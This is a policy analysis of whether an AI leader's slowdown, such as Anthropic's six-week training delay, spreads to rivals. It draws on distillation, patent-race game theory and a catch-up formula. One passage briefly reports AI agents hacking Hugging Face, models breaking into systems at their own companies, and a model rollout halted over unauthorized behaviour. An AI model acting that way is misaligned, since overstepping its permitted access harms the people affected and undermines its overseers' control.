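# Fast followers in AI development: does a slowdown by the leader spread to its competitors?

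## What it means for a slowdown to spread

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intent). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. When a leading developer delays training like this, do its competitors slow down too?

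In this report, the leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI systems at a given moment. A follower is one that is behind the leader and trying to catch up, and a fast follower reproduces the leader's advances soon after they appear, usually at lower cost. Restraint means deliberately delaying or limiting the training, internal use or release of a more capable system. A slowdown spreads if a follower advances more slowly than it would have if the leader had not slowed down.

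A good deal of AI policy depends on whether a slowdown by the leading developer spreads to its competitors. A developer that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a less cautious one, but if its rivals slow down too, everyone has more time. The debate in 2026 has mostly been about pacing, which means limiting the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, not necessarily stopping it. Amodei, for example, asks for pacing but calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable".

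### Four ways a follower can respond

A follower can copy the leader's restraint, either because its managers share the leader's worry or because staff, customers or politicians start to expect the follower to do so.

A follower can slow down when the leader does because it has less to copy. Part of a follower's progress comes from the leader's work, through publications, hiring, theft and above all distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* likens Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at moments go faster than the boat but never passes it.

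When the leader slows down, a follower can continue at the same pace if its own research drives its progress. It can also speed up because first place now looks winnable, which may justify spending more money and taking more risk.

Copying the leader's restraint is a choice, and the follower can reverse it at any time. A follower that runs short of material slows down without choosing to, even if it thinks the leader's caution is foolish. Showing that a rival copied restraint requires knowing what it decided and why, while showing that it ran short of material requires knowing where its progress was coming from.

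A slowdown can count as having spread even when the follower tries to speed up. A Chinese developer might double its budget on hearing of an American pause and still end up slower, because there is nothing new to distil. Over a longer period, a follower can partly choose how much it depends on the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to a Chinese press report in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader.

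### Raw lead and catch-up time

Two numbers, both in months, can describe how far ahead a leader is. The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped completely. The two can differ, because a follower six months behind will catch up in six months only if it keeps up its speed after the leader stops.

Suppose the leader and the follower each advance one step a month, with the follower six steps behind. A fifth of the follower's progress comes from its own research and four fifths from the leader's work. The leader's contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up. Then the leader stops. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a follower that relies only on its own research.

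| Months since the leader stopped | Gap in steps, dependent follower | Its speed (steps a month) | Gap in steps, independent follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | – |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | – |

The raw lead is six months in both cases, but the dependent follower takes twice as long to catch up. The table also shows how much the slowdown spreads. In the first six months, the dependent follower covers about four steps instead of the six it would have covered had the leader kept going, even though nobody at the follower decided to slow down.

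This arithmetic simplifies a model by the economist Li Gan. The full version, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), lets research accelerate as AI helps with it. In that version, a follower that is six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan chose the 81% to fit two judgements in *How to pace the US frontier*, rather than measuring it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judged in that report that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. The arithmetic therefore shows how the time needed to catch up can differ from the lead, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is.

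The difference between raw lead and catch-up time matters for policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". By the AI Futures Project's figures, democracies could slow by around six months before this happens if "lead" means raw lead, and by about a year if it means catch-up time.

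### Training, internal use and release

A developer can delay training a new model, using a finished model inside the company (most importantly for research into the next model), or releasing it to the public. Anthropic's announcement included some of each. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, lists a later start to training, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and a hold on the general release of some newer models until the company's filters against misuse improve.

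The six-week training delay made the headlines, but it may do the least to slow capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. These model estimates are highly uncertain, but the ordering is plausible because a company whose best AI is helping to build the next one loses more by idling that AI than by starting one training run late.

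Delaying a release affects copying followers soonest, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. If copying gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, they lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides may hardly change. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because the leader's capabilities keep growing internally. Spies can also still steal an unreleased model.

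If the leader delays training a model, its existing models stay on the market, so followers have as much to copy as before until the date when the delayed model would have come out. After that, they have less to distil and less to steal. If the leader instead waits before using a new model internally, followers are not affected until its later models arrive late.

Rivals also cannot copy a practice they cannot see, or at least cannot be sure the practice they are copying is real. They can fairly easily notice a missing product, but not training schedules or internal use. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

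### Companies, countries and a leader that keeps changing

Restraint is unilateral if it does not depend on what rivals do, and conditional if a party offers or continues it only while its rivals do the same. Anthropic's November delay is unilateral. According to Tech Trenches, a pledge Anthropic made in June 2026 was conditional on every rival slowing as well.

Conditions are easier to enforce between companies in one country, because a single government has authority over all of them. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American developers to slow down with little further preparation. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so both would have to agree, and each would want to check that the other was complying.

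Followers also differ in how much they depend on the leader. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies wholly on its own research catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. The big American companies look more like that follower than Chinese developers do, because the United States has much more AI computing power than China. It has about nine times as much according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), and about sixteen times as much according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A slowdown by one American company would therefore probably spread to the others mainly through choice or regulation, if it spread at all, while a slowdown of the whole American industry could also spread to China by leaving Chinese developers with less to copy.

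Calling one company "the leader" is a simplification. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of public models that Tom's Hardware cites in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. But such rankings leave out unreleased models, and ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, so the top-ranked company may not have the strongest system.

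With several companies this close, a leader that delays by a few months can lose its lead before anyone has had time to react. Having close competitors also weakens the delay's effect on companies that copy the leader. A Chinese developer waiting for the next Claude can distil OpenAI's latest model in the meantime. A shortage of new models to distil would slow China much only if most of the leading American companies held back together.

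### What would have happened anyway

A slowdown has spread if a follower moves more slowly than it would have if the leader had not slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (Tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters for pacing is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed, which today's gap does not show. A follower's speed alone also cannot show whether a slowdown has spread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If followers are accelerating similarly, one of them could move faster than it did last year and still be slower than it would have been if the leader had not slowed.

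The opposite mistake is to see imitation where there was none. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Shortly afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said his company would do the same. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that on the same day Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027, citing safety.

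The two companies showed restraint within hours of each other after a common shock, which is an event or run of events that makes several developers slow down at once, so that one seems to copy another. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic went viral, had publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and lawmakers from both American parties had responded. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates.

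The details partly distinguish the two. Altman adopted Amodei's proposal on evaluators, so the form and date of that pledge very probably came from Anthropic, although OpenAI might have promised something similar within weeks under the same pressure. The postponed listing had no counterpart at Anthropic, which went public on November 19. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28, barely two weeks after the essay, but gave the model's unauthorized behaviour as the reason. Admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development, because a company can copy that practice and still train as fast as before.

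The November delay is a cleaner test because Amodei did not tie it to any incident, but any effect on rivals won't be visible for months. Even then, other causes will also affect when rivals release their models. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Anyone measuring how Chinese developers responded to American restraint will have to exclude delays like that one.

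### Four views

People disagree about which response dominates, and some expect companies to respond differently from countries. President Donald Trump and his former AI adviser David Sacks broadly hold that rivals press on and overtake. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and for Sacks "every month counts". ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours argue that followers slow down because they depend on the leader, so an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than most people fear. Amodei holds that rival companies copy restraint, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. The 1,224 AI company employees whose July 2026 letter thezvi reprinted in *Frontier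 Lab Employee Open Letter* come closest to the view that restraint spreads only when it is conditional and can be checked. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked for the tools to slow down together.

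## The view that rivals press on and overtake

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment to pause AI development under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. If the company's models became too capable for its safeguards, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the pledge covered releases as well as development.

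Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while the rest continued with weaker safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

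Anthropic's support for this view is stronger evidence than support from a company that never worried about AI would be. Anthropic thinks AI could be catastrophic and had promised to stop if necessary, but still concluded that stopping alone might do harm.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever other developers do, and another of measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the industry list includes security strong enough to keep even leading states from stealing and misusing a model. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list if other developers do not.

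Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. The promises apply to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If only one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

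The conditions for a delay will be hard to meet. Developers keep their best models in-house for months, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. One careless competitor would also cancel the promise to match the others. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in.

Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for the rewrite. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it might have needed were beyond any single company, and the think tank RAND describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". In June, Amodei added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of safety requirements can leave a company spending 95% of its compliance effort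 on things that matter very little.

In the same announcement, the argument applies only to restraint that Anthropic thinks is too burdensome to take on alone, such as a long pause. The company introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own in May 2025, with a manageable burden. It also credits the 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

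### The same argument between countries

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals. He had told Good Morning America in June that a pause would work only if countries and AI companies all agreed to it.

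Amodei fears coming second because of how much power he expects AI to confer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

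The blogger thezvi finds Amodei's position incomplete, because the worry about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause risks only part of the US lead, provided companies can restart quickly and the government notices in time that China is still racing.

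Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject even the slower pace that Amodei asks for. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows. Andreessen also opposes restraint in itself. Fortune (2024) quotes him calling AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Alberto (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump's remark about winning AI was his answer to Amodei's September proposal.

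Anthropic and the accelerationists both expect rivals to press on if the leader slows down, but only Anthropic considers this regrettable. If every rival credibly agreed to slow down, Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge would no longer apply, but Andreessen would still object to regulation.

### Why rivals would carry on

The usual model for this reasoning is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide once whether to hold back or press on, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

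| | B holds back | B presses on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A presses on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by pressing on and 3 by holding back. If B presses on, A gets 1 by pressing on and 0 by holding back. A should press on either way, and so should B, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In this game, A's restraint has no effect on B's best choice, so a slowdown does not spread. But B doesn't speed up either, since it was going to press on anyway. A model has to include the gap between the two to explain why the leader's slowdown might make a rival try harder.

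### Why rivals might speed up

Economists studied this in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with a case where a tiny head start decides who wins. Two firms pay the same amount for each month of research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. The prize is large enough to make research profitable for one firm but not for two.

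Suppose both firms stay in the race. The one that started earlier will be the first to have enough experience to profit from continuing to the end, even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the late starter will have to quit and will have wasted its money. The late starter can foresee this, so it drops out at once.

That result depends on the follower having no way to jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied two versions of the race in which it can. In one, research proceeds in stages, and a follower can get lucky and finish a stage first. In the other, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In both versions, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower gives up only when it is far enough behind. AI development looks more like these versions, because companies hide their best models and a new method can change which company is ahead.

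A model published by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985, which Vickers (1985) also sets out in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, examines how far ahead a leader must be before its rival quits. The lead required depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is, how efficient its research is and how much of the race is left. A government that sees AI as a matter of national survival might therefore stay in the race when a company equally far behind would quit.

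Later models added chance. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

A leader that slows down could therefore lose ground in two ways. Its own slower progress narrows the gap, and then a follower that had cut its spending, or given up on first place, sees a chance to catch up and spends more. The leader may not regain its place, as Intel found in chipmaking.

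The effect should be largest for followers that had become discouraged, and it isn't clear that many of the main competitors in AI have. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google, Meta and several Chinese developers were still competing in late 2026. A company a few months behind is probably working close to its limit already, so it couldn't speed up much if the leader paused.

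In one of Vickers's models, which he compares to a tug-of-war, the first side to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize, and both sides markedly reduce their efforts once either has a clear lead. A rival that overtook a paused leader by a wide margin might then slow down, although it would probably still win. People who argue that rivals would press on and overtake rarely mention this implication.

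Laboratory evidence for this is mixed. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model with people competing for a prize. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted, and wide gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), players tried hardest on average when they were tied. The idea that close rivals compete hardest therefore has some support, but the idea that distant followers give up looks weaker. If fewer distant followers give up in the first place, a pause by the leader would bring fewer of them back into the race.

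### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the possibility that the race ends in catastrophe, which none of these patent-race models include.

In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

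A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins and all choose full safety. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model, when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1.

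| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 for two teams and 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 for five. More teams means more risk because a team's safety level matters only if it wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so it gives up less by cutting safety to improve its chances.

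A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. At this level of enmity, its safety level is its capability divided by the number of teams. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead over the runner-up, which tends to shrink as the number of teams grows.

More teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. This is because the best of five teams is more likely than the best of two to be capable enough to take full safety precautions. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

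The version of the model with public capabilities comes close to Anthropic's reasoning. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. It can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. If it chooses 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, which leaves the public very slightly less safe than if the leader had chosen 0.3. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could have chosen 0.6 and still won. In this model, a leader can hold back by as much as its lead and still win, which is roughly the limit Amodei sets for democracies.

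The finding that knowledge raises risk, which weakens the case for more openness among AI companies, comes from a game in which each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can change speed as they go, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

### What the argument assumes

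In all these models except the Kassab and Xie experiment, where players could learn from each other, followers advance through their own work. Gan's model of AI development drops this assumption, so a follower can slow down when the leader stops, even if it is just as determined to overtake. The argument about incentives still holds, but the leader can pause for longer before a follower overtakes it.

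In most of them, whoever comes first also takes the whole prize. Vickers contrasts such "tournaments" with research competition in which a firm's costs fall gradually as it does more research and nobody wins outright. AI companies' ordinary business looks more like the second kind, since a company with the third-best model still has customers. A company that is a month late would then lose roughly a month's worth of advantage, which it might accept in exchange for better safeguards. Vickers also modelled a series of races in which each result affects the next, and found that intense competition for customers can let one firm become more and more dominant. Losing the lead could therefore still do serious harm to a company, even without a single prize for coming first.

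The case that first place is decisive is stronger between countries, but Amodei's comparison with Marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year gap. It has little bearing on a six-week delay, or even on losing the whole American lead over China, if that lead is only four to eight months. Someone who holds this view could reply that when AI speeds up AI research, a few months could soon bring as much progress as several years once did. This is a serious reply, and it implies that a six-week pause would set a leader back more late in such an acceleration than early on.

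Rivals' behavior is harder to predict if they fear the same disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, all the competitors fear it and still take risks to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster would end both firms' profits and neither firm can win outright. Racing is the only stable outcome in that model when the risk is low, but holding back becomes worthwhile when the risk is high enough. Whether rivals press on may therefore depend partly on how dangerous they think AI is, and Trump and Amodei disagree about that.

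### Whose interests the argument serves

The argument that rivals would overtake a leader that slowed down suits any company that would rather not stop. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to do nothing on safety that would much interfere with its business plans. Accelerationists also have financial interests. Fortune notes that Andreessen's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

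Critics are also suspicious of Anthropic's calls for a joint slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed pacing. A slowdown that binds every company could preserve Anthropic's lead.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out. Anthropic also said in its February announcement that it could have kept the old policy's form by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

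The new policy has some protection against using rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by saying that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must set out what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. However, Anthropic can redact the public version, and it can change the policy. Its six-week delay in November 2026 is better evidence of good faith because it did not ask rivals to do the same, though the delay is a small sacrifice compared with the open-ended pause it once promised.

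Even if Anthropic is sincere, making the argument in public can help bring about the race it describes. Thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If a rival was willing to hold back as long as others did, it now has less reason to expect that they will.

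## The view that followers slow down because they depend on the leader

ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours expect an American slowdown to slow Chinese AI companies too, and the AI Futures Project relies on the same argument when it says that the United States could slow down alone. Economic research on imitation, which predates AI, gives some idea of how much a follower saves by copying and therefore how much it loses when there is nothing left to copy.

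### Why following is cheaper

A leader that spends a billion dollars on a new training method may find that it doesn't work at all, while a follower that has seen the method work takes much less risk. The follower can also avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. If the leader tries ten methods and one works, a follower that learns which one worked has to pay for only one set of experiments. It can learn this by reverse-engineering the finished model, mostly by querying it many times, or by hiring people who built it.

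These savings wouldn't all end at once. When the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped, it no longer has proof that the next step is possible. But staff who leave the paused company could still take unused ideas with them, and a long pause might lead more staff to leave.

In 1981, the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared imitation with invention for 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as inventing it and took 70% as long, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The cost included every step of legally bringing out an imitation, from applied research to building the plant and starting to market it. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the remaining 14 the innovating firm estimated the money and time an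 imitator would need.

Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much. The innovator had often made related products and gained know-how that patents don't disclose and rivals can't easily get.

Patents did little to stop imitators. Within four years, rivals had copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample, and Mansfield reports that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by only 11%. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives and found that, in semiconductors and computers, being first and learning from experience protected innovations far better than patents did. If AI is similar, a leader that slows down gives up some of its best protection against imitators.

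The 1981 figures also give a rough idea of how much an imitator would slow down if it had to invent everything itself. At the average cost ratio, a firm with a fixed budget that had previously only imitated would advance at 65% of its former speed.

AI may well be easier to copy than these products were. An imitator in the chemical industry still had to pay for its own factory and marketing, so it probably saved more on the research alone than the 65% suggests. Dataconomy quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it. However, Hassabis was talking about Chinese AI companies in conversation and gave no data for the figure.

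### Countries that catch up

The classic argument about countries comes from *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), in which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backward countries often industrialized quite differently from advanced ones, including at a different speed. A latecomer can borrow from a large backlog of foreign inventions and adopt the newest technology without resistance from people who use the old one. Economists call these the advantages of backwardness.

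Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, later modeled this formally. Followers in their model catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing, but copying tends to become more expensive, which slows them down. In the long run, discoveries in the leading economies determine the world's growth rate. If the leaders stopped making discoveries, the followers would copy the remaining ones and then grow only as fast as their own inventions allowed.

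A Chinese AI company has perhaps half a year's worth of foreign technology to borrow, compared with decades' worth for Gerschenkron's latecomers. An American halt would therefore affect the company within months.

The history of industrialization also gives a reason to doubt this view. Fishlow (2003) explains in a review of Gerschenkron's book that follower countries found substitutes for things they lacked that had seemed necessary for growth. A Chinese developer with no new American models to copy would presumably move people and chips from copying to its own research. It may be well placed to do so. Some economic models of growth imply that a country can absorb foreign technology only if it also invests in research, so a company that copies well probably already employs people who could invent.

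### Gan's catch-up formula

Gan turns the idea into an equation. Let G be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. The follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is its own research and δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying, which Gan calls diffusion. In the earlier example, where the gap was six steps and copying supplied 0.8 steps a month, δ is about 0.133.

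If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. Own research removes the same amount every month, while copying removes a fixed fraction of whatever is left. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Solving for the time gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

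Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 4, copying was contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

To compare this with the raw lead, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. The raw lead is then the gap divided by the follower's speed, or G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves a formula that contains only u:

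T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no copying, the ratio is 1, and it rises without limit as u grows.

The AI Futures Project's catch-up time is about 12 months and the middle of its range for the raw lead is six months, so the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2. A u of about 3.9 gives this ratio, because 4.9 × ln(4.9) ÷ 3.9 is about 2. The share of the follower's progress that comes from copying is u / (1 + u), which is 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 80%.

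The table repeats the calculation for raw leads of four and eight months, with the catch-up time still at 12 months. The last column gives the speed the follower falls to once it has caught up and has only its own research.

| Raw lead (months) | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Share of progress from copying | Final speed, compared with before the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 6% |
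| 6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 42% |

A follower that is closer behind comes out as more dependent because the calculation works backwards from the 12 months. If it is only four months behind and still needs a year to catch up, it must be very weak on its own. So even if the AI Futures Project is exactly right about the 12 months, its range for the raw lead allows anything from a follower that almost stops to one that keeps two fifths of its speed.

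### How far to trust the 12 months

The 80% figure is only as reliable as the AI Futures Project's judgement, because the project gave no calculation for it. If a follower six months behind needed nine months instead of 12 to catch up, copying would account for 58% of its progress.

Other assumptions give very different answers. If AI resembled the average product in the 1981 study, so that a follower without a leader kept 65% of its speed, a six-month lead would last about 7.4 months. If Hassabis's remark were literally true of speed, it would last 28 months. You can use the formula to check whether someone's beliefs about copying are consistent with their beliefs about the lead, but not to determine which beliefs are right.

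One way to check the 12 months is to compare computing power. In the fuller version of Gan's model, where research accelerates, a follower relying on its own research would advance at 13% of the leader's full speed from the same level of capability. The leader could match that speed with 1.7% of its computing power. Parrack and 80,000 Hours estimate that China has far more than that, about 6% to 11% of the American total.

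Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so those figures would give the follower between a quarter and a third of the leader's speed. In one of Gan's variants, the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed. Copying then supplies 61% of its initial progress, and it catches up in 9.1 months. Nine months therefore looks like a better guess than 12 if Chinese researchers use their chips about as well as American researchers do and devote a similar share of them to research.

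The estimate may need to be lower still. Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so the follower can't move people or chips away from copying or raise its budget when first place comes within reach. According to the view that rivals press on and overtake, they would do both, which would shorten the catch-up time.

However, Gan's equations include copying only by the follower, but *America First*, an essay written soon after the July 2026 letter by AI company employees, points out that Chinese companies pioneered several techniques now central to American models. If a Chinese developer passed a paused American one, the American company could restart as a follower and benefit from cheap imitation itself. Losing the lead would then do less harm, unless whoever is ahead can use the time to do something irreversible.

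### A leader that slows without stopping

Most proposals for pacing involve moving more slowly, so the case of a complete halt is less relevant than it may seem. Let ν (nu) be the leader's new, steady speed. The gap now grows by ν each month and shrinks by a + δG. It settles where the two balance, at

G* = (ν − a) / δ

If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (ν ≥ a), the gap never closes. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes the race first.

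Suppose the leader halves its speed in the earlier example, where the follower's own research supplies 0.2 of its one step a month. The gap narrows from six steps and settles at about 2.2. A constant gap means both are moving at the same speed, so the whole slowdown eventually spreads and the follower also moves at half speed. This happens gradually, and after a year the follower is still moving at 0.6 steps a month.

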